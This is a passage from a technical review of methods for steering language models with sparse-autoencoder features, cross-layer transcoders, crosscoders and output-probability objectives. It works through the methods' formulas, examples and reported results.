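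Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, questions whether the generated texts are necessary. Morise builds a vector from how often each feature fires in a target set of texts, and estimates the effect of an edit by passing it through the SAE's decoder and back through its encoder, so the design step needs no text from the steered model. Morise tested whether the vectors could make a chat model ask a particular kind of question, such as one about causes or alternatives, without naming the kind in the prompt. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the vectors outscored a direct instruction for five of the seven kinds, provided that the questions stayed well formed. The steering baseline was another SAE method that starts from contrasting texts, so we don't know whether SAE-TS, with its roughly one billion tokens of measurements, would have done better. Morise's method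 is one of a group that optimise within the autoencoder's feature space.

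## Optimising the intervention inside the autoencoder's feature space

SAE-TS takes a lot of compute because it measures how steering vectors change generated text. Like FGAA, a less compute-intensive approach starts from existing texts with and without the wanted property. The researcher compares the feature activations of the two groups and works out which change would turn one group's activations into the other's. The decoder then converts that change into a steering vector. Most of these methods generate no text with the steered model until the vector is ready.

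### Cleaning a difference in means

The lightest use of the dictionary is to improve a vector that someone has already computed. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, score each feature by the gap between its average activities in the two groups, divided by the sum of its variances within them. Their method, SDCV, multiplies the activities of the $k$ best features by a factor $m$, decodes, restores the reconstruction error, and takes the difference in means of the rebuilt activations. The decoder is linear, so this works out as

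$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} (\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-})\, d_j$$

where $v$ is the ordinary difference in means and $\bar z_j^{+}$ and $\bar z_j^{-}$ are feature $j$'s average activities in the two groups. SDCV therefore removes nothing from $v$. It adds a second vector made only of selected features, which can easily outweigh the first because $m$ runs from 10 to 100.

Zhao and colleagues tested six properties on Llama-3.1-8B, including flattery and political speech, with 50 prompts each. SDCV raised the success rate of the difference in means by 2 to 16 percentage points, nearly 7 on average, and that of a linear probe, a classifier whose weights serve as the steering vector, by an average of 9 points. These gains are modest for such a small test, in which one prompt accounts for 2 points. The researchers also tried 35 combinations of $k$ and $m$ on this model, so some of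 the improvement may come from having more settings to choose from.

SDCV selects features by their statistics, which are unreliable when there are few examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, select them by their descriptions instead. In their method, SAE-RSV, GPT-4o-mini reads the description of every feature that is more active in the wanted texts and decides whether it relates to the behaviour. The final vector is

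$$v' = \alpha_1 v - \alpha_2 v_{\mathrm{noise}} + \alpha_3 v_{\mathrm{useful}}$$

Here $v_{\mathrm{noise}}$ is a weighted sum of the decoder directions of the irrelevant features. The vector $v_{\mathrm{useful}}$ is the average of the directions of relevant features that the examples missed. The researchers found these features by looking for similar descriptions. With 50 pairs of examples per behaviour, they judged 93.6% of the features in the original vectors to be noise.

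On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SAE-RSV beat the plain difference in means by 8 to 14 points on all five behaviours tested. For example, 34% of replies were flattering with SAE-RSV, compared with 20% with the difference in means. SAE-RSV also beat fine-tuning on the same pairs. However, Wang and colleagues tuned four settings for each behaviour, and their only prompting baseline was "You are a helpful assistant", which contains no instruction to produce the behaviour.

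The subtraction may also remove too much, because Wang and colleagues weight each noise feature by its average activity in the wanted texts, not by the difference between the groups. For example, a feature that averages 10 in the wanted texts and 9.9 in the others contributes little to the difference in means but gets a large weight in $v_{\mathrm{noise}}$. Adding a feature, meanwhile, may not produce what its description names, as with the month feature in Gemma-2-2B.

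### Training a vector on a few features

In *SAE-SSV*, He, Jin and colleagues (2025) build the whole edit from features. To make film reviews positive, they start from 10,000 reviews, half of them negative. For each feature, they divide the variance between the two groups by the variance within them, and keep the 128 features with the highest ratios. They then train 50 linear probes on random subsets of the reviews and rank the 128 features by the size of their average weight. Finally, they keep the smallest set of top-ranked features that best separates the groups.

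The vector $v$ starts as the difference between the class centres, $\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$, which are the average feature activities of positive and negative reviews. All entries outside the chosen set are zero. Training then takes a negative review with feature activities $z$, forms $z' = z + v$, and minimises

$$\lVert z'-\mu^{+}\rVert^2 - \lVert z'-\mu^{-}\rVert^2 + 0.5\,L_{\mathrm{LM}} + 0.01\,\lVert v\rVert_1$$

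The first two terms pull the review towards the positive centre and away from the negative one. The language-modelling loss $L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ penalises edits that damage the model's text. The last term keeps the entries of $v$ small and pushes the least useful ones to zero.

One might expect the first two terms to bring $z'$ to rest at the positive centre, but they don't, because the squares of $z'$ cancel:

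$$\lVert z'-\mu^{+}\rVert^2 - \lVert z'-\mu^{-}\rVert^2 = -2\,z'\cdot(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}) + \text{constant}$$

Suppose a feature averages 4 in positive reviews and 1 in negative ones. Raising it from 1 to 4 gives a loss of 0 − 9 = −9. Raising it to 11, far above what is typical of a positive review, gives a lower loss of 49 − 100 = −51. The sum of the class-distance terms always decreases as the feature is pushed further in the starting direction, and the sparsity penalty is usually too weak to prevent this, so only the language-modelling loss sets a real limit.

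SAE-SSV is weak evidence for choosing edits by features alone, because most of its success depends on the language-modelling loss, which is an output objective. On Llama-3.1-8B, the full method made 63.2% of continuations positive and 13.3% incoherent or otherwise unusable. Without the language-modelling loss, only 28.6% were positive and 43.3% were unusable. The untrained starting vector made 13.7% positive, hardly more than the unsteered model's 12.3%.

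He et al. compared this method with four others, including a difference in means, on three models and three tasks, and it had the highest success rate every time. Its lead was large for sentiment (63.2% against 45.6% for the next best on Llama-3.1-8B) and small for making the model state falsehoods (34.1% against 31.2%). The vectors were less reliable on new data. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the falsehood vector raised the success rate from 32.4% to 48.9%, but unusable answers rose from 9.8% to 41.3%.

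A vector's effect can also be hard to guess from its list of chosen features alone. The most heavily weighted features for sentiment include criticism of film characters, which makes sense, but the top ten for falsehood on the same model include punctuation, dental health and botanical terms for fruit.

### Thresholds and the missing gradient

He et al. add their vector to the feature activations after the encoder computes them. It would be more direct to search for a vector in the model's activation space by gradient descent, using the encoder to check whether the wanted features rise, but the encoder's thresholds make this hard.

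Suppose a wedding feature reads zero unless its pre-activation, the number that the encoder compares with a threshold, exceeds 1. Before the edit, the pre-activation is 0.2. An edit that raises it to 0.9 brings it close to the threshold, but the feature still reads zero. The gradient is also zero at both points, because a small change in the pre-activation does not change the reading, so the optimiser cannot detect the progress. At 1.1, the reading jumps to 1.1. On a prompt about tax law, every wedding feature is probably off, so the gradient would give the optimiser no direction on exactly the kind of prompt that needs steering.

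SAE-SSV avoids the problem by treating feature activities as free variables, so the gradient passes through the decoder and the loss but never through the encoder. However, encoding the finished activation might not recover the chosen activities, some of which the encoder could never produce. For example, the sentiment vector for Llama-3.1-8B has a weight of −6.76 on the feature for criticism of film characters. If that feature's activity is 2, the edit makes it −4.76. The decoder can still turn this into an activation, but the feature's description covers only positive activities.

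SDCV needs no gradient to scale features, but thresholds still limit it because multiplying a zero activity by $m$ leaves it at zero. JumpReLU sets most activities to zero in the Gemma dictionary, so Zhao and colleagues tried only 50 and 100 features there, compared with up to 50,000 on Llama.

### Gradient descent towards a class centre

In *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025) also treat feature activities as free variables, and they compute a new edit for each prompt. They wanted Phi-3-mini, a small chat model, to give feedback on C++ programs at a chosen level of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills from remembering to creating. They edit queries, the vectors an attention head uses to decide which tokens to read from, and train a separate SAE for each head in one middle layer.

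The model first writes an ordinary reply. The encoder turns the queries for the prompt and reply into feature activities $z$, and gradient steps then move $z$ to raise the probability of the target class $T$:

$$P(T\mid z) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z-c_T\rVert^2)}{\sum_k \exp(-\lVert z-c_k\rVert^2)}$$

where $c_k$ is the average of $z$ over examples of class $k$. The decoder turns the result back into queries, and the model continues from there. The researchers found that setting $z$ directly to $c_T$ made the outputs less varied. Gradient steps keep more of what is particular to each prompt.

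The gradient of $\log P(T\mid z)$ has a simple form:

$$2\Big(c_T - \sum_k P(k\mid z)\,c_k\Big)$$

With two classes, the direction equals $2\,(1-P(T\mid z))\,(c_T - c_{\mathrm{other}})$. This is a difference in means in feature space, with steps that shrink as the target class becomes more probable. The method therefore has a natural stopping point, which the distance terms of SAE-SSV lack. With more classes, the direction also depends on which wrong classes $z$ is close to.

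*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, tests the method on text mazes, where a program can check whether the model wrote a short, safe or long path as intended. On Qwen3-4B, steering produced the safest path in 15.2% of mazes, compared with 3.7% for worked examples in the prompt. But the same gradient method applied to the plain queries, without an SAE, reached 14.8%. Across three models and three kinds of path, the SAE added at most 1.5 points. It helped more with Bloom's levels, where GPT-4o judged 25.4% of the steered feedback to be at the intended level with the SAE and 21.1% without it, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing.

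Most of the benefit in the mazes therefore seems to come from the gradient steps or the choice of queries, and little from the features. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas did find that sparsity makes the edits cleaner. When they replaced the sparsity penalty with one that only keeps activities small, the edits moved $z$ relative to the untargeted class centres by up to 4.9 times as much. But they measured this inside each autoencoder's own feature space, so it doesn't show that the edits had fewer side effects on the text.

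### Matching firing rates

DESSIRT, Morise's method, replaces the iterative search with a formula based only on how often each feature fires, not how strongly. A target set contains examples of the kind of text the model should produce, and an anchor set of texts represents the model's state before the edit. The method turns each set into a list of firing probabilities, one per feature.

The first step is to measure how far apart the two sets are. For a feature that fires with probability $p$ in the target set and $q$ in the anchor set, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

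$$H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p) - \tfrac12 H(q)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. The divergence is zero when $p = q$, and grows as the feature becomes a better clue to which set a text came from. A feature that fires in 90% of one set and 10% of the other contributes 0.53 bits. At 50% and 40% it contributes less than 0.01. DESSIRT adds these up over all features and looks for the edit that brings the total down.

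This requires a prediction of how an edit changes the firing rates. Decoding the edit and re-encoding it gives the change $\Delta u$ in each feature's pre-activation. A smooth S-shaped curve then replaces the hard threshold, so that each firing rate changes by roughly

$$\beta\, q(1-q)\,\Delta u$$

where the constant $\beta$ sets the steepness of the curve. The gradient no longer vanishes below the threshold, but the original problem returns in a milder form. A feature that fires 1% of the time responds only about a twenty-fifth as much as one that fires half the time. If a feature never fires in the anchor set, the formula predicts that no edit can switch it on.

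Adding a second-order term makes the total divergence a quadratic function of the feature activities in the edit. DESSIRT adds features one at a time. If a candidate has slope $e$ and curvature $c > 0$, its best activity is $-e/c$, which lowers the divergence by $e^2/2c$. A candidate with slope −4 and curvature 8 lowers it by 1, while one with slope −3 and curvature 3 lowers it by 1.5, so DESSIRT chooses the second. After each addition, the algorithm recalculates the activities of all the features chosen so far.

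When the curvature is close to zero, the formula gives a very large activity. Morise therefore calculates a second divergence, from a reference set such as general text, and rejects any candidate for which this divergence exceeds a fixed limit. The limit applies to each feature separately as it is added, so the finished vector can still exceed it. In the main experiment, the reference set was a pool of all seven kinds of question, so the limit restricted drift from those questions, which is a narrower safeguard than restricting drift from ordinary text.

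### Seven kinds of question

Morise tested steering a chat model towards one kind of question. Another model wrote target questions on debate topics, and Morise kept 10,000 to 16,000 of each kind. A judge model then measured congruence, the share of steered outputs that were of the intended kind, over 200 new topics.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best congruence exceeded 0.9 for consequences, implementation, evidence and alternatives. It was about 0.7 for criteria and causes and 0.6 for scope. DESSIRT beat SDCV on every kind except scope. These peaks include outputs that lost some fluency or form. When Morise required an average format rating of at least 4.5 out of 5, the best congruence fell to 0.85 for evidence and 0.44 for causes. A direct instruction scored 0.855 for causes.

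The results on Gemma-2-9B-IT were better, particularly at layer 31, with a format rating of at least 4.9.

| Kind of question | DESSIRT | SDCV | Direct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.975 |
| Causes | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Scope | 0.925 | 0.595 | 0.255 |
| Consequences | 0.960 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| Implementation | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.750 |
| Evidence | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.910 |
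| Alternatives | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.910 |
| Average | 0.946 | 0.884 | 0.820 |

Scope accounts for about three-quarters of DESSIRT's average lead over each rival. At layer 20, where SDCV did better on scope, the two steering methods were almost level (0.865 and 0.858). The comparison with the instruction is also biased, because the same judge, using the same definitions, had filtered the texts from which both steering methods learned. Those methods could learn what the judge counted as a scope question from thousands of approved examples, an advantage the instruction lacked.

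### Predicting generation from one layer

DESSIRT relies on the assumption that re-encoding an edit with the same encoder predicts how the model will write. Morise justifies this by supposing that average firing rates stay roughly constant from one generated token to the next. The month feature is a clear counterexample, because re-encoding its direction predicts months, but the model writes digits. The effect approximator in SAE-TS can capture such cases.

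The prediction also simplifies the encoder. The Llama dictionary keeps only the 256 strongest features at each reading, so raising one feature can push another out of that set. The formula does not account for this because it treats each feature separately.

Morise tested part of the assumption by feeding prepared questions to Llama and adding the vector at layer 16 for a single token. The divergence from the target set was measured at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31. It followed a smooth, roughly parabolic curve as the strength changed, and was lowest at a similar strength in each layer. The edit therefore still moves the features towards the target 15 layers later. Some of this agreement is expected because the residual stream carries the added vector to later layers.

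The effect on the next token was harder to interpret. The divergence curve looked almost the same as before, but each measurement averages four tokens, so it still included the edited one. Morise concludes that little of the effect carries over, and that steering has to continue at every token. People normally steer this way, and each steered token then becomes part of the context for the next. A single edit to prepared text cannot test this feedback. The high congruence scores show that the vectors often work, but not that the predicted firing rates were right. Running the steered questions back through the unedited model and comparing their firing rates with the prediction would test this directly.

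### The cost of not measuring the text

DESSIRT used about 100,000 short questions to build all seven vectors, and SAE-RSV used 50 pairs per behaviour. Neither needs the tens of millions of steered completions that SAE-TS used. However, choosing the steering strength still requires generating text. For each kind of question and each layer of Gemma, Morise tried 17 strengths and two budgets on 200 topics, or about 6,800 outputs. SAE-TS also needs a search over strengths, so DESSIRT and SAE-RSV greatly reduce the work of building a vector but not of tuning it.

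These methods don't provide evidence of cause. Existing texts show which features accompany a property, but a feature can accompany wedding text without making the model write any. The statistics can still find useful features. In a second experiment, Morise used a first-order version of DESSIRT to move answers from harmful to harmless. Of the ten most influential features, only four fired on dangerous content or on phrases of refusal and compliance. The other six fired on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". The vector still got the best overall safety ratings of the steering methods compared, perhaps because a reply that opens this way tends to continue cautiously. The firing rates could not have confirmed that effect before the model wrote its answers.

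Like Morise, the other papers leave SAE-TS out of their main comparisons, so the cost in steering quality is still unknown.

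## Using features that span several layers as the target

The methods so far read features from one layer at a time, but an edit also affects the layers above it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, measured how much of an edit's effect passes through other features. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Features for "accountant" were already active before the model wrote the article. Multiplying their activity by five made models that had failed to write "an" much more likely to do so. When the researchers froze all the other features during the same edit, the effect was far weaker and hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore went through other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an".

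An SAE at the edited layer cannot measure any of this. Researchers could train one SAE per layer, but a concept that persists through ten layers may then appear as ten features with ten descriptions, which they would have to match before an objective could treat them as one target. Cross-layer encoders learn features that span layers, so in principle a researcher can specify one target and measure an edit's effect on the whole computation.

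### Transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders

The simplest relative of these encoders covers only one layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, proposed the transcoder, a sparse imitation of an MLP. It reads the MLP's input $h'_\ell$ and predicts the MLP's output $m_\ell$:

$$z_\ell = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell} h'_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat m_\ell = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell} z_\ell + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}$$

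An SAE feature describes something an activation contains, while a transcoder feature describes a step the MLP performs. Per-layer transcoders are a set of transcoders, one for each layer.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) keeps the same encoders but lets each feature write to later layers too. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prediction for layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones:

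$$\hat m_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k\to\ell} z_k + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}$$

A crosscoder has one shared list of features, which it computes from the activations of all its layers together. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, a 2026 paper on how these features combine, gives the form

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_\ell \big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\big)\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell} z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}$$

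Other crosscoders predict later layers from earlier ones or compare two models, but this version rebuilds the layers it reads.

| Dictionary | What a feature reads | What it helps to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | One layer's activation | The same activation |
| Per-layer transcoder | One MLP's input | That MLP's output |
| CLT | One MLP's input | The outputs of that MLP and all later ones |
| Crosscoder | The activations of several layers | The same activations |

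### What an edit can change in the reading

Suppose a researcher adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at layer $L$ while the model processes a fixed text. The activations below layer $L$ do not change. For $\ell \ge L$, the activation at layer $\ell$ changes by $\alpha v + r_\ell$, where $r_\ell$ is the total change in the outputs of the attention modules and MLPs between layers $L$ and $\ell$, so $r_L = 0$.

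Let $w_j^\ell$ be the encoder weights with which crosscoder feature $j$ reads layer $\ell$. The feature's pre-activation then changes by

$$\Delta p_j = \alpha\, v\cdot\sum_{\ell\ge L} w_j^{\ell} \;+\; \sum_{\ell>L} w_j^{\ell}\cdot r_\ell$$

The terms for layers below $L$ have dropped out, so a feature that the crosscoder computes mainly from early layers barely changes, whatever the edit does to the model's behaviour. For example, suppose a wedding feature has a threshold of 1, and on wedding text four layers contribute 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to its pre-activation, a total of 2. On neutral text they contribute nothing. An edit at layer 3 that gives layers 3 and 4 the same activations as wedding text does produces a pre-activation of only 0.5, so the feature's activation is zero. To reach the threshold, the edit would have to push those two layers twice as far as wedding text does.

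The first term of the formula causes the opposite error. As with an SAE at the edited layer, it measures only the overlap between the steering vector and the encoder weights, but a crosscoder adds up this overlap across every layer from $L$ onwards. An optimiser could therefore raise the reading by aligning $v$ with the sum of the weights, even if the model did not respond. Subtracting the first term from the reading would avoid this, because the model's response is in the second term.

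Each feature in a CLT has its encoder at one layer. On a fixed text, an edit at layer $L$ can change only features whose encoders are at layer $L$ or later. This can be a problem because CLTs tend to put features at early layers. Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders with a CLT on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and the CLT replaced the whole chain with features at layer 1. Steering the model towards Copenhagen at a middle layer would not change those layer 1 features, and the CLT might have no later features to take their place.

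The training objective encourages this arrangement. Besides the reconstruction error, Ameisen and colleagues penalise each active feature by

$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}\rVert\, z_i\big)$$

where $\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}\rVert$ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined together. The tanh function levels off at 1, so one strong feature that writes to ten layers costs at most $\lambda$, while ten strong features that write to one layer each cost close to $10\lambda$. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows where this can lead, using a toy model of Boolean logic whose true computation is known. The CLT rewrote a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations. It matched the toy model's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps, and common sparsity penalties encouraged the rewriting. The evidence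 for the same problem in real language models is preliminary. For steering, a hidden step is serious, because an edit that acts on that step has no feature to show it.

### Counting an effect twice

Writing a cross-layer feature into the model is also harder than writing an SAE feature. A CLT feature at layer 12 of a 26-layer model has 15 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 12 to 26. Ameisen and colleagues warn that turning the feature up by adding each vector at its own layer can double-count its effect, because later MLPs also respond to the earlier additions to the residual stream and may produce the same contribution themselves.

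A three-layer example shows how the error grows. Suppose a feature normally adds one unit of some direction at each layer. The second MLP adds its unit by outputting as much of the direction as the residual stream already contains, and the third adds its unit by outputting half the amount the stream contains by then.

| Procedure | Added at layer 1 | Added at layer 2 | Added at layer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
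| The feature is active naturally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Decoder vectors at every layer | 1 | 1 + 1 | 1.5 + 1 | 5.5 |
| Constrained patching of layers 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the second row, the second MLP adds its own unit to the one the researcher added. The third MLP then receives three units from the stream instead of two, so its response is also too large.

Ameisen and colleagues solve this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, change the feature's contribution to each MLP output in that range, and hold those outputs fixed so that a change to one MLP's output does not affect the others. The model then runs normally from the end of the range. In the example, this gives the correct total because only the third MLP recomputes its output.

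The result depends on the range of layers. In one test, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The features for "Analytics" act mostly through features in layer 13 and above that promote parts of the acronym. If the range includes those layers, it freezes the features that should carry the effect. For each group of features, the researchers chose the end layer at which suppressing the group reduced the output most. This choice is reasonable for checking whether a link exists, but it tends to overstate the link's strength.

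Constrained patching doesn't produce a steering vector either. It changes several layers at once and fixes the attention patterns at their values from an unedited pass, so each prompt needs that pass first. It also misses any effect the edit would have on where the model attends. For ordinary steering, it is simpler to add only the feature's first decoder vector and let the later layers respond. In the example this also gives a total of 3, but the later layers of a real model may reproduce only part of the feature's remaining outputs, particularly if the CLT attributes outputs to the feature that something else caused.

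### Features that affect one another

A feature objective adds up changes in features as if each had an independent effect. This assumption fails for MLP neurons because their response is not linear. Suppose a neuron outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise, and it receives +1 from a wedding feature and −1.5 from a tax law feature. Raising the wedding feature's contribution by 0.4 leaves the output at zero, because the total input is still negative. On a text without tax law, the same change would raise the output by 0.4.

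*Interactions between crosscoder features* measures how common this is. At each MLP neuron, it finds the feature with the largest contribution and treats all other contributions as interaction. The interaction from feature $j$ at neuron $k$ is proportional to

$$\lVert (W_{\mathrm{out}})_k\rVert \cdot \big|z_j\,(W_{\mathrm{in}} d_j)_k\big|$$

where $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the MLP's own input and output weights. The formula multiplies how strongly the feature drives the neuron by how strongly the neuron writes to the output. In an ordinary crosscoder on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the largest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total absolute input from features at a neuron. An objective that treats features separately would therefore miss a good deal of what happens in the MLPs.

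Penalizing the interaction in the training loss raised that share to 60% with almost no drop in reconstruction quality. With a somewhat stronger penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. At a penalty five times as strong, however, the crosscoder kept only half of its original fidelity in the middle layer. The crosscoder had only 1,536 features, too few for the fine-grained targets used in steering, although the trade-off looked similar on much larger models. In the paper, grouping features by their interactions also gave meaningful clusters, which could help a user decide which relatives of the target to exempt from the penalty in a feature objective.

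CLTs have a related problem, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. The direct influence of one feature on a later one depends on the overlap between the first feature's decoder vectors and the second's encoder weights. With millions of features, many pairs overlap strongly by accident even though they are never active together on ordinary text. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games had no clear link to games. Such connections have no effect on ordinary text, but a steering vector can activate combinations of features that ordinary text never does.

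### Cost and accuracy

A full CLT on a 26-layer model such as Gemma-2-2B has

$$\frac{26 \times 27}{2} = 351$$

decoder matrices, against 26 for per-layer transcoders. Both need 26 encoder matrices, so with equal numbers of features per layer the CLT has about seven times as many parameters. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features on this model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU. For the 9B version with 5 million features, the estimate is about 3,800 hours.

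Working outside the large laboratories, Draye, Palit and colleagues (*CLT-Forge*, 2026) trained a CLT on the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. A dictionary of this kind with 65,536 features per layer has about 20 billion parameters, compared with about 1 billion in the model itself. The researchers compressed the stored training activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made CLT training faster and more accurate on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Its CLT activates exactly 360 features per token and learns during training how to divide them among the layers. Fixing the number makes it easy to skip inactive features, which, together with a better division of work among GPUs, made each training step 2.9 times as fast. The method left 27.1% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32.2% for the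 JumpReLU recipe, which also used more features per token. A CLT that activates exactly ten features in every layer did almost as well, at 27.6%.

The unexplained share is higher than these averages in the middle of the network, where researchers often steer. With the fixed budget, it exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19. The flexible budget lowered it in those layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, and did so by taking features from the end of the network. That left the last layer with an average of less than one active feature per token, so an edit near the output has few features to change. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features in the dictionary cuts the unexplained variance by only about 11%. If that trend held well beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

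A stricter test is to replace all of a model's MLPs with the CLT's predictions and run the result. When Ameisen and colleagues did this to the 18-layer model with their largest CLT, which has 10 million features, the modified model's top next-token prediction matched the original's in half of cases. They used only prompts for which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% probability, which makes the test harder than on typical text.

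### Cross-layer against per-layer transcoders

Most direct comparisons use the replacement score, the share of the prompt's influence on the output that passes only through features and never through reconstruction errors. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. The completeness score, which measures the share of the influence that features supply at each step, was almost the same for both (0.80 and 0.78).

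The large gap in the first score may therefore come mainly from shorter chains. On another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If features supply 80% of the influence at each of 2.3 steps, about 60% remains at the end. If they supply 78% at each of 3.7 steps, about 40% remains. Both results are close to the reported scores, although this rough calculation mixes figures from two prompts. The CLT's advantage would then depend on collapsing chains, which may also hide real steps in the model.

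*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison on GPT-2 by researchers from five organisations. They gave the per-layer transcoders four times as many features per layer to make the total number of parameters roughly equal. The CLTs still had better replacement scores on 260 prompts at the levels of sparsity that matter in practice, but the per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". The ranking was the same on Llama-3.2-1B. The comparison is good evidence that CLTs give more compact explanations for the same number of parameters, but it doesn't test whether their features respond correctly to an edit.

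In a closer test, Ameisen and colleagues built a version of the model from CLT features, corrected it to match the original exactly on one prompt, then made the same changes in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and larger dictionaries matched the size of the effects less accurately. Predicting a steering vector's effects from a CLT alone is therefore risky beyond the next few layers. Reading CLT features while the real model runs avoids this particular error, because the real model computes the effects.

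### From testing circuits to choosing vectors

In constrained patching and Hanna and Ameisen's fivefold multiplication, researchers change features they have already selected and check whether the output responds as their account of the circuit predicts. A cross-layer feature objective would start with the desired changes in features and search for the vector that produces them. These circuit experiments, and the comparisons between transcoders, don't compare such a vector with one chosen using a single-layer SAE or output probabilities. They support the idea that effects spread across layers, but they don't show that targeting cross-layer features steers better.

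One way to run the search would be to borrow the mathematics of circuit tracing. Ameisen and colleagues compute the influence of one feature on another by holding fixed the attention patterns, the MLP outputs and the scaling factors that normalise activations. What remains of the model is linear, and a matrix $J$ describes how it carries a change from the edited layer to a later one. A steering vector would then change the pre-activation of a later CLT feature $t$ by about

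$$\alpha\, v^{\top} J\, w_t$$

where $w_t$ holds the feature's encoder weights. This avoids the threshold problem, because it gives a gradient even when the feature is inactive. But holding the MLPs fixed leaves out their response to the edit, which was the main reason for looking beyond one layer.

Measuring features on the generated text would capture that response. SAE-TS could replace its SAE with a crosscoder and keep the rest of its procedure. The unedited model processes the steered text from the first layer up, so even features that the crosscoder computes mainly from early layers could become more active. Training the crosscoder would take compute on top of that needed to generate the text, and the benefit might be small because the layer-12 SAE is already applied to the same text. Applying both dictionaries to one set of steered texts, and fitting a separate effect approximator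 to each, would show whether the additional layers lead to better steering vectors.

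## Choosing a vector by the output probabilities it produces

With an output objective, a researcher supplies a reply that the model should give and searches for the vector that makes this reply most probable. The search needs no feature dictionary. It targets the wanted behaviour directly, which avoids relying on a feature's description. Such a description can be a poor guide to what steering with the feature produces, as the month feature showed. The search can also find vectors for concepts that have no feature of their own. London has none in the Gemma-2-9B dictionary, but an output objective would need only some text about the city.

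Choosing a vector by the output probabilities it produces also avoids a problem with contrastive activation addition, which records the activation at an answer letter. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked whether Llama-2-7b-chat's continuation agrees with the letter. One question asks whether to keep some buried gold secretly or report it. The researchers appended the letter for keeping it, added the wealth-seeking vector, and let the model continue. The model wrote that it could not recommend claiming the gold. The activation at that letter is a doubtful basis for a wealth-seeking vector because the researchers inserted the answer and the model then rejected it.

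### The basic problem and its gradient

With prompts $x_i$ and target replies $r_i$, the problem is

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert \le c}\;\sum_i \sum_{t} \log p_v(r_{i,t}\mid x_i, r_{i,<t})$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the reply, $r_{i,<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $c$ limits the length of the vector. At each position the model reads the target reply so far instead of its own text, so one pass gives every term for a prompt and training requires no generation.

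The gradient starts at the output. The model computes a score, or logit, $s_k$ for each token $k$ and converts the logits into probabilities. The effect of each logit on the target token's log-probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(r)}{\partial s_k} = \mathbf{1}[k=r] - p(k)$$

When a target has a probability of 0.001, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 0.999, close to the maximum of 1. The output objective therefore still provides a gradient when the target is unlikely, unlike an SAE feature, which has no gradient below its threshold.

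Backpropagation then carries the gradient down through the later layers. It uses their weights to work out how each activation affects the logits, but leaves the weights unchanged. If $g_t$ is the gradient that reaches the edited layer at position $t$, the gradient for the vector is

$$\nabla_v = \alpha \sum_t g_t$$

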